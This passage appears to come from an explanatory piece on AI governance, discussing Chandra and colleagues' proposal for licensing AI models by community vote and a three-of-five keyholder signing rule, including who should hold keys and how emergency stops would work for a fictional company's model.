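Chandra and colleagues leave catastrophic or irreversible harm to the separate safety limit, not the vote. They also consider general-purpose consumer chatbots a poor fit for the vote, because these systems have no definable community of affected people and could do catastrophic harm. The fictional company's model would probably be a poor fit for both reasons. A city's electricity system is a good fit because its residents are known and can see whether the power stayed on.

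The vote also leaves open who signs. Its result becomes a licence only when somebody uses the signing key, and Chandra and colleagues accept that whoever holds this key is the real governing authority. They suggest giving it to a quorum of the voters' representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent (a neutral party that holds the key for the others).

### Choosing five keyholders

The fictional company could keep its three-of-five rule but choose better keyholders. The head of safety should stay, because nobody else knows the model as well, and should be able to stop the model alone in an emergency. The auditor should stay too, but the regulator should appoint it. The data-centre firm earns money every month the model runs, so its key could go to a representative of the hospitals and other customers. They would also lose from a shutdown, but unlike the firm, they would suffer if the model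 gave bad advice.

The government would hold one key through the regulator. It could also order an emergency stop, which would lapse after 14 days unless three keyholders confirmed it. A minister who wanted to silence a newspaper's AI system would need support from people outside the government to keep it off for longer.

The rule for appointing keyholders needs as much care as the signing rule. Under a three-of-five rule, anyone who can replace three keyholders can approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. If the regulator holds one key and appoints the auditor, who holds another, it already influences two of the five. The company, the hospitals and the university should therefore each independently choose one of the other three keyholders, and nobody should be able to remove a keyholder during a renewal.
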